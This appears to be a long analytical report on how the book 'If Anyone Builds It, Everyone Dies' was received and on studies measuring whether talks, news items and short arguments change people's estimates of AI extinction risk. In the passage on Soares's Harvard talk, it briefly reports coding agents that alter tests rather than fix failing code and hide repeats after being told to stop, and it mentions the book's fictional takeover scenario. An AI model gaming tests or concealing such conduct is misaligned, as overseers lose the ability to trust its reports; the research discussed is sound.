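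The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* opened by comparing the AI world to an arcane religion, with priests and worshippers. It then called the book "a fully apocalyptic account" and found some of its predictions more convincing than others. *Book Review*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, presented Yudkowsky as a figure from Greek tragedy whose warnings about AI's power were intoxicating as well as alarming. It said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Readers who stopped after the opening of either review would have learned more about how strange the people involved were than about why training might produce the wrong goals.

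The specialist reviews examined the book's argument. Collier shares the worry about superintelligence but thinks the book makes the case badly. She mainly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have hardly changed their views since 2008, although the technology is now completely different. She also faults them for barely discussing fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it in a short time. She counts two sentences on it in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. Yet the claim that humanity gets one attempt seems to depend on it, because researchers could learn from the failures of weaker systems if AI improved gradually, but may get no second chance after a sudden leap. Yudkowsky replied to a draft of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she wasn't convinced.

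She also finds the authors' use of evidence selective. They cite the odd behaviour of current chatbots as a sign that AI grows in alien ways, but leave out that developers have since made such behaviour rare. Yudkowsky now bases his conclusion on the fact that programmers don't write AI by hand, but he reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected that they would.

Alexander recommended the book to ordinary readers, but he found the same gap. In the authors' fictional scenario, a system called Sable becomes dangerous because a new technique lets it think much harder on more chips. He suspected they had invented the technique to make their story work. He covered the argument, the rival probabilities and the policy, and complained that the authors had written too much about chip inspections and too little about how major countries might ever agree to them. His review was probably the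 fullest short account available, but it appeared on a blog whose readers mostly knew the subject already.

MIRI itself described journalists' reactions as "often polarized". Even hostile reviews repeated the book's central claim, so they could have led more people to think of AI extinction risk unprompted while making it seem less likely.

### The AI risks the press usually covers

When the book came out, the press was writing mostly about other dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, dating from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to identify the negative effects each article described and sort them into seven categories. They based their comparison on the 12,385 articles that described any harm.

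| Share of articles mentioning each kind of risk | United States | United Kingdom | South Africa | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 44.6% | 25.1% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 25.9% |

Extinction through loss of control falls under another category, AI safety failures and limitations, which 20.0% of the American articles mentioned. Israel had the highest share, at 21.4%. But the category also includes unreliable chatbots, so the share of articles about extinction must have been smaller, probably much smaller.

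Right-wing American outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets, and social, economic and environmental harm in 25.7%, compared with 36.7%. When right-wing outlets wrote about malicious use, they were often accusing somebody of making AI "woke". In covering safety failures, left-wing outlets tended to describe weak safeguards in products like ChatGPT, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this last contrast rather than counts, but it suggests that an appearance on *War Room* may have reached an audience that had already heard talk of extinction.

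The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls and ends eleven months before the book came out. It therefore shows the coverage the book was competing with, but not whether coverage changed afterwards. MIRI says that mainstream reporting on the industry now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence. Somebody could check that by running the same analysis on articles from 2025 and 2026.

### Did the book leave a trace in national opinion?

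From 29 September to 5 October 2025, starting thirteen days after the book's publication, the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

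Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 66% of respondents considered potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But extinction hardly stood out, since 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever creates it, and the other risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%. Respondents had also just read, in a description of superhuman AI, that it might follow soon after expert-level AI and that critics warn of "extreme risks", so their answers are partly reactions to that description.

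Respondents most often said they got information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. This fits a campaign built on interviews, but the survey had no question about the book. For guidance on AI safety, respondents most trusted university researchers and international bodies. One in five trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so being worried about AI doesn't necessarily make people receptive to guidance on it.

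The Institute described the survey as the first large one of its kind, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 and found mixed views of AI, with trends similar to those in their 2022 survey, but they measured general attitudes, not fear of extinction. YouGov provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It asked about AI ending the human race, and 43% were concerned in June 2025 and 45% the following spring. Given the usual margins of error, those figures are compatible with no effect or with a rise of several points.

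Search data could show whether the launch caught the public's attention. Google Trends scores a term's busiest week at 100 and scales the other weeks relative to it. A spike in mid-September would therefore show when people were curious, but not how many were curious or what they concluded.

The Existential Risk Observatory found that unprompted awareness rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025, a more promising result for the book, but the book was on sale for only the last three of those 20 months. Awareness had risen by 3 points in the year to April 2024, and at that pace it would have reached 20% by December 2025 without the book. The remaining 4 points are well within the noise of such small surveys.

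Other events also took place between the two surveys. On 22 October 2025, public figures called for a halt to the pursuit of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and released its poll alongside it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Bannon had hosted Soares the month before, so the book may have contributed to the statement. If it did, the effects of the two would be impossible to separate.

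A 9-point rise among all adults would be about 24 million people, nearly two thousand times the number of hardcovers BookScan could have recorded in the first two weeks. If the book raised national awareness, it must have done so mainly through interviews and news coverage. The Observatory didn't ask respondents whether they had come across any.

In a December 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It reported that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the issue, and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. These people were talking to the book's publicists, so they may have exaggerated to be polite. MIRI also said it needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages work. A Harvard study of a talk about the book comes closer to measuring this, but only for that audience.

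## Did a talk about the book change the minds of its audience?

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at the Harvard Science Center, and about half of the people in the hall answered the same questions about AI before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, on average, they gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterward. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches at Harvard, moderated the event, so the two people on stage also wrote the study.

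Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that today's language models learn from human writing, which may make them better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people value. But nobody on stage held the sceptical view, so Soares could always answer last.

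*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports on the talk. Soares asked the audience to imagine mad scientists breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" to run factories and weapons, an analogy for how companies grow AI through training instead of designing it. He also described coding agents that change a test instead of fixing the code that fails it. When told to stop, he said, they apologise profusely and sometimes do it again but hide it better. When someone raised research into how AI reaches its conclusions, he replied that it was too slow to keep up. He compared AI to an oncoming train, but he also called himself an optimist and complained that people overlook the "If" in the book's title.

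### What the survey asked, and who answered

In the first question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kestin and Soares took the question from a survey of AI researchers and added the instruction "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so an answer of 40–60% counted as 50%.

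Respondents next rated their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". They then said how far they agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and gave their occupation or role. After the talk, they also reported how much they had heard before that day about the arguments for existential risk.

About 180 people attended, of whom 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 people, and based their main analysis on that group. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, although this was a Harvard event. Half worked outside academia, and 13 were retired.

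| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Chose 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence (out of 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

Most of the audience, 54 people, chose the same range for their estimate before and after the talk. Another 29 chose a higher range afterward, and six chose a lower one. Some of the 54 may have changed their minds a little, since a person could go from 41% to 59% without leaving the 40–60% range.

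The median rose by 20 points and the mean by only about 6, because the median can only take one of the seven midpoints. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th in order. It went from 50% to 70% because the number of people choosing 60% or more rose from at most 44 to at least 45. In principle, one person changing their answer could have done that. For example, if five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the median is 50% and the mean is 54%. If one of the 50s becomes a 70, the median jumps to 70% but the mean rises only to 58%. The study's abstract gives the medians, but the mean is a much better guide to how far this audience moved.

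Agreement on the global priority question had little room to rise. Converted to head counts, it went from 83 to 85 of the 89 people, while strong agreement went from 65 to 76. After the talk, some people who already agreed did so more strongly, but very few others came to agree.

### Newcomers moved most

The best predictor of change in people's views in the study was how much they had already heard about the subject. The table shows numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

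| Heard about the arguments before | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not published |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Kestin and Soares left out the single person who had heard nothing at all. But the other groups account for only 28 of the 29 rises, so that person must have gone up. Weighting each remaining group by its size roughly reproduces the overall average:

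(15 × 12 + 31 × 10 + 32 × 3 − 10 × 4) / 88 = 546 / 88 ≈ 6.2

The missing person and rounding explain the small difference from 6.4, the gap between the two means.

The percentages for the smaller groups represent very few people. Nine people made up the 60% of near-newcomers who raised their estimates, and two made up the 20% of self-described experts who lowered theirs. If those two experts had each been as likely to go up as down, there would have been a one in four chance of both going down. Kestin and Soares call the expert result tentative and suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's objections. That is possible, but two people are too few to show much about experts in general.

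Familiarity also seems to predict whether people changed their answer better than it predicts how much they changed it. The nine near-newcomers who changed their answer gained about 20 points each, or one range in the middle of the scale. In the moderately familiar group, the 12 who went up must have gained at least 27 points on average for the mean across all 31 people to rise by 10.

The simplest explanation is that people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. This fits the results of a much longer project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours of work, and the sceptics'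 median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public. However, the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade for reasons other than knowledge. The Harvard survey also would not have detected the sceptics' change, since both of their figures are under 5%.

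If an hour of these arguments permanently added 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, people who had already heard a great deal of them should have arrived at the Harvard talk with higher estimates than newcomers did. But Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and the estimates people gave beforehand. After the talk, people with less familiarity tended to give higher estimates than people with more. Data from one evening aren't enough to tell whether the effect of a first hearing fades, people who follow the subject also learn the counterarguments, or newcomers who attend a talk about extinction are unusually worried to begin with.

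The pattern is a little less certain because respondents rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments could well decide that they had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing new might choose "a great deal". That would link low familiarity with large changes even if both groups had arrived equally well informed.

### What else could have raised the answers?

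The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people's answers would have changed after an hour-long talk about something else. Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high or low scores to land nearer the average the second time. *Single group, pre- and post-test research designs* (2012) includes a re-analysis in which learners with higher first scores consistently gained less than those with lower ones. Regression probably didn't cause the rise at Harvard. People who came because they felt especially alarmed that week would tend to give lower estimates the second time, and Kestin and Soares found that first estimates did not significantly predict who moved.

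Demand effects are a more serious worry. The organisers told respondents that they would compare answers from before and after the event, and the speaker's view was printed on the cover of his book. Kestin and Soares accept that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates, and say that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

Research on demand effects gives them some support. In *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), political scientists told some of their more than 12,000 participants what result they hoped to find, and the results didn't change. Even paying people to give the expected answers did not reliably produce them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the effects are probably limited and that good design normally deals with them. But the 2019 experiments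 took place online, where participants had no speaker in front of them to please, and good design would normally include a comparison group.

Asking the same question twice may have hidden part of the effect. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments with 13,163 American adults, which randomly varied whether people answered the main question only at the end or at the start as well. Measured effects were slightly smaller when people answered twice, possibly because people like to be consistent. However, these experiments compared different messages or wordings, so any drift common to both conditions would cancel out, which could not happen at Harvard.

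Kestin and Soares offer one positive argument that the changes were real. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match), which they take as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who wants to agree with the speaker can report both a higher number and more confidence in it. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points out of 5, among people who had heard only a little before. Many of them may have started with little more than a guess, and the 40–60% range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", is a natural choice for someone guessing. An hour of argument could turn that guess into a more confident opinion, whether or not the confidence was justified.

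The study also reports large likelihood ratios. Nine near-newcomers changed their answers, and all nine raised them. If up and down had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the study gives a ratio of 512 to 1. For the whole audience, the ratio is 3,734 to 1. These ratios all but rule out random variation, but they don't help to distinguish persuasion from politeness, because both would push answers upwards.

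The best evidence that politeness doesn't explain the whole rise is probably the 54 people who gave the same answer twice. They knew what Soares believed and could have pleased him with one tap. Some were presumably near the top of the scale already, and others may have had firm views, but pressure to be polite should have moved more of them if it was strong enough to explain the entire rise.

### An audience that was already worried

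*Harvard Science Book Talk* (Harvard University, 2026) advertised the event with the book's full American title, which ends "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and said that the race to build superhuman AI had put humanity "on the path to extinction". An audience drawn by this advertisement was not going to be representative of the country. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers the original question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares give all these comparisons and warn that the dates and populations differ.

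Self-selection could bias the result in either direction, partly because people who already answer 90% have little room to raise their estimates. About 91 attendees did not respond. If none of them had changed their estimates, the average rise across the whole audience would have been 6.4 × 89/180, or about 3 points. It could have been even lower if people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave without answering.

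A debate in Toronto three years earlier suggests that a talk's effect depends on who else is on stage. In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing towards the sceptics. The share agreeing with the motion fell from 67% to 64%, according to the discussion under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post by von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark. At the start, 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system then failed and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the swing could easily be due to who replied. Still, the result doesn't suggest that hearing the case that AI is an existential threat reliably raises concern when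 capable opponents answer it.

### "Largely unimpeded"

The headline figures are easy to misread because respondents were instructed to estimate the probability assuming that nobody restrains the companies. That estimate can differ a great deal from the risk a person actually expects.

A listener might see a 70% chance of catastrophe if the companies go unrestrained and a 10% chance if governments step in, and consider the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, but her correct answer to the Harvard question is 70%. If the talk convinces her that unrestrained development carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and that governments have a 70% chance of acting, her overall estimate falls to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%, while her survey answer rises to 80%.

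This is close to what Soares wanted people to conclude, since he argued that superintelligence would be deadly but could be stopped. He told the audience that stopping it would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because advanced chips depend on fragile supply chains. The 70% median is therefore not evidence that half the audience thought a catastrophe more likely than not. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the wording may have raised the audience's estimates relative to those of the AI researchers. The wording can't by itself explain the rise during the evening, because it was the same both times, though some people may have noticed the condition more after discussing it for an hour.

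As the book's co-author, Soares had an interest in the outcome. The published counts and ratios are consistent with one another, and the paper is open about most of its weaknesses, so there is no particular reason to distrust the data. His involvement matters more for how the paper presents the data, for instance in treating rising confidence as evidence that people updated their beliefs. The talk probably did raise some newcomers' estimates of the danger from unrestrained AI, at least briefly. It is unclear how much of the 6-point average was due to persuasion, and Kestin and Soares didn't survey people again later to see whether the effect lasted.

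### What a better study would add

A randomly chosen comparison group would be the most useful addition, and it needn't be expensive. Organisers could invite more people than they can seat, draw lots for the places, and offer everyone else a later date. Both groups would answer the survey on the same evening, so that researchers could compare how their views changed.

The number of people needed is modest. Judging by how many of the 89 moved and how far, individual changes had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of roughly 14 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

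2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 14² / 6² ≈ 85 people,

or 170 in all, slightly fewer than came to hear Soares. Comparing newcomers with experts would take several times as many.

Researchers already use comparison groups in related work. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law. The lab compared their answers with those of 273 people in a control group. The discussion was about the use of algorithms in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare, not extinction risk, but the method would also work for a talk about the book.

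An independent team should run the survey and ask about familiarity before the talk. The team should ask for both the overall probability of catastrophe and the probability if companies go unrestrained, then contact people again after one month and after six. A third group could hear a sceptic such as Narayanan for the same length of time. If that group's estimates fell as much as those of Soares's audience rose, it would suggest that newcomers tend to move towards the view of whoever has just spoken to them.

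## How far does one article, video or argument shift a reader's view?

Soares's audience at Harvard chose to spend an evening on AI extinction, but most people meet the idea in a news article, a short video or a few lines of argument on a screen, often while looking for something else. Researchers have paid people to read or watch such material and measured their views immediately afterwards. In these tests, average estimates of the probability of catastrophe rose by 1 to 11 percentage points, depending partly on the material and on how the researchers asked the question.

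### Articles and videos from the news

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the earliest of these tests in December 2022. It showed one news article or video to each of ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults. The items ranged from a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning to a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Participants answered the Observatory's usual open question about the causes of extinction, and estimated the probability that AI would cause it in the next century, both before and after seeing the item. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as higher if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. By that measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants, and the average probability estimate went from 13.5% to 20.3%.

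In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test on 350 Americans with seven new items, again with 50 people for each. It also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Awareness rose in | Average probability | Average concern | Had some trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | +8 points | +1.5 | over 80% |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | +9 | +1.5 | over 80% |
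| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 | +1.3 | over 80% |
| Time, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | +11 | +1.3 | over 80% |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | between about 30% and 48% | +4 | +1.3 | over 80% |
| Fox News article, an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 30% | +4 | +0.9 | 55% |
| Fox News video, the White House's response to concerns about AI | about 30% | +8 | +0.7 | 62% |

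The awareness figures are easy to overrate. People who have just watched a report about dangerous AI will naturally think of AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction. Their second answer therefore mostly shows that the report put AI in their minds, which is closer to agenda-setting than to persuasion. Perhaps more surprisingly, about half of the participants still did not move AI up their lists, although a few must have already put it first.

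The probability figures are better evidence of persuasion, but with only 50 people per item, a few people can account for most of a rise in the average. That probably happened to some extent with CNN and the Fox video, because their means rose by 8 or 9 points while their medians rose less than those of most other items. The Observatory also had no control group, so its results share the main weakness of the Harvard survey.

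An arithmetic error in the Observatory's write-up makes the rise between the two rounds look far steeper than it was. Before reading or watching the items, 6.9% of participants named AI in December 2022 and 12.3% did in April 2023, which is given in the write-up as "a growth of 178 percent". The second figure is 178% of the first (12.3 / 6.9 ≈ 1.78), so the growth was 78%. Since both figures predate exposure to the items, the rise doesn't measure the items' effect. It is part of the longer series that had reached 34% by August 2026.

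### Does it matter which outlet carries the story?

The Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets have a greater impact. More than 80% of participants shown an item from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time had at least some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. The Fox items also did worst on awareness and concern. This comparison can't establish that trust made the difference, because the stories differed as well as the outlets, though it seems reasonable that people learn more from sources they trust.

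Chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between the items. The four strongest items combined (200 people) scored 19 points higher than the two from Fox (100 people), a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. The gap between CNN's 48% and Fox's 30% is only about 1.9 standard errors, so on its own it could be chance.

Content is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. The Fox video covered the White House's response to people's worries, while Russell, Marcus and Yudkowsky each argued at length that companies should stop or pause. Viewers who heard an expert explain a concern had more reason to adopt it than viewers who saw officials respond to it, and would probably have changed their views more even if both groups had trusted their outlets equally.

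The two articles in Time are the best evidence that content matters, because readers had the same outlet to trust or distrust. Yudkowsky's raised the average probability by 11 points and the other by 4, a gap as large as any between two items in the test. (Otto Barten, who co-wrote the article with the smaller effect, founded the Observatory, so the organisation at least did not suppress an unflattering result.) The Fox video also raised the average probability about as much as The Economist did, which is hard to explain if trust in the outlet is what counts.

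A proper test would show everyone the same article and randomly vary the name at the top. Researchers would need about 110 people for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 48% and 30%. The Observatory recruited more people than that, but spread them over too many stories to answer the question.

### One argument at a time

A news item mixes arguments with a speaker's manner, a headline and often ominous footage. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried to isolate the arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read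 one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those shares describe 500 people, 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. Even if the arguments had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 17. So the main poll is weak evidence that reading one short argument raises people's estimates at all, and fairly good evidence that it doesn't raise them much.

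One of the eleven texts was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, but also among the three that people found most compelling, perhaps because they thought it made a good case about music. A campaigner who tests messages by asking people how convincing they are could therefore choose one that doesn't change anybody's mind about extinction.

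The appeal to expert opinion, which advocates use constantly, did worst of all, probably because of the number it included. Participants read that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to extinction, but their own estimates had averaged 24% beforehand, with a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and takes the experts seriously should lower their estimate, while someone who starts at 1% might well raise it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing very destructive tools or events moving too fast for anyone to manage. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent came next.

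#### When readers also see the other side

In the first of the four polls, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose answers they report, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't move. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on the whole. AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". The comparison is suggestive at best, because the sample is tiny and the two versions ran in separate rounds instead of going to randomly chosen groups.

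Still, it fits the Toronto debate, where the audience swung slightly towards the sceptics. It may also explain why estimates rose at Harvard despite Kestin's objections, because Soares replied to them, whereas in the AI Impacts poll the objections came last. An experiment could test whether the last word matters by giving one group the argument alone, a second the argument and an objection, and a third both plus a reply.

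#### How the answer format changes the result

Grace and Young had participants answer by typing a number, moving a slider or choosing a button with a range on it, and the format made a big difference. With a slider, answers shifted much more, both up and down. It is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice, so someone who meant 20% both times might leave it at 20% and then at 23%, and the researchers would record a rise. Buttons can hide changes within a range, as at Harvard.

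People also gave much lower estimates with the buttons than with a blank box before they had read any argument. Young suggested that buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, which may well be right.

Ranges cause a further problem because the average shift depends on which number researchers use for each range. Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. If someone picks 1–5% and then 5–25%, the middle rises from 3% to 15%, or 12 points. The geometric mean rises from √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.2% to √(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2%, or 9 points. Using the middle therefore makes the same change of answer count for a third more.

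These details explain some of the difference between AI Impacts' 1.3 points and the Observatory's roughly 7, but probably not most of it. The Observatory used whole articles and videos, several of them by well-known experts, while the AI Impacts texts were short and anonymous, and Grace and Young themselves considered some of them weak. The questions also differed. The Observatory's participants started from 13.5% in the first round, so they had more room to rise than people who already averaged 24%. Both tests asked the same people twice, so participants in either could have changed their answers to please the researchers. But people who had just watched a professor call for an emergency halt could probably guess more about what the researchers wanted than people who had read a paragraph and its title.

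Comparing people who know a lot about the subject with people who know little can't replace tests like these. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Reading about AI safety may have made the others more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have been more likely to read about it.

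### Victims, fear and hope

Extinction is abstract, and people tend to respond more to one person in trouble than to a large number. Researchers tested whether this holds for AI risks in a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Every participant read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

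All the stories raised concern, and those about individual victims raised it significantly more. Readers also found these stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference in concern. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers controlled which story people read, but not how vivid each reader found it. A reader who was more upset for some other reason might also call a story vivid.

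The result is hard to apply to writing about extinction, which has no victims yet. The researchers' most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. Unlike the others, it described an invented future event, so a victim needn't be real to have an effect. But a poisoning is far easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and it involves people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control. Readers could become more worried about AI in general without thinking more about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly found that existential risk was the least effective of the themes it tested for mobilising people.

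A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results as Johanna, tested the effects of fear and hope in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Unlike the Observatory's tests, the experiment had a randomly assigned control group. Three other groups each read a different version of an article about catastrophic AI risk: one frightening, one hopeful, and one that began frightening and became hopeful. The frightening version raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating.

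But readers found the frightening article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, apparently because its readers had more faith that regulation would work, though the margin was small and could be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most. A commenter from the Observatory pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so some other feature of the writing could have caused these differences.

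Changing what people believe about AI doesn't always change the policies they support. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which adults who read about the rapid development of AI predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but hardly changed their policy preferences. Johanna's articles raised support for regulation more, perhaps because they were about catastrophe rather than fast progress.

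### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings think such messages work too well. They argue that a speculative catastrophe draws limited attention away from harm AI already does, such as discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. Some add that this suits AI companies, which would rather talk about hypothetical machines than face regulation of the products they sell. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Scientific American*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote that AI policy should rest on relevant research, and complained that too many AI publications come from corporate labs or academics funded by industry.

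The distraction argument claims that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype about AI and more influence for technology executives, and that these effects distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment than warnings about extinction, and that more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone dealing with current harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if people speak only of abstract future systems and play down what is happening now, or if executives use the subject to argue for self-regulation.

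Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument that concerns ordinary readers. The two political scientists ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

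Participants who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's capability of causing existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The question asked how likely AI was to cause the harm "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording could mix different judgements, and in later experiments they also asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

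Reading about extinction mostly did not lower people's ratings of present harms, which should have fallen if the stories were a distraction. The perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. The one result in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where readers of extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

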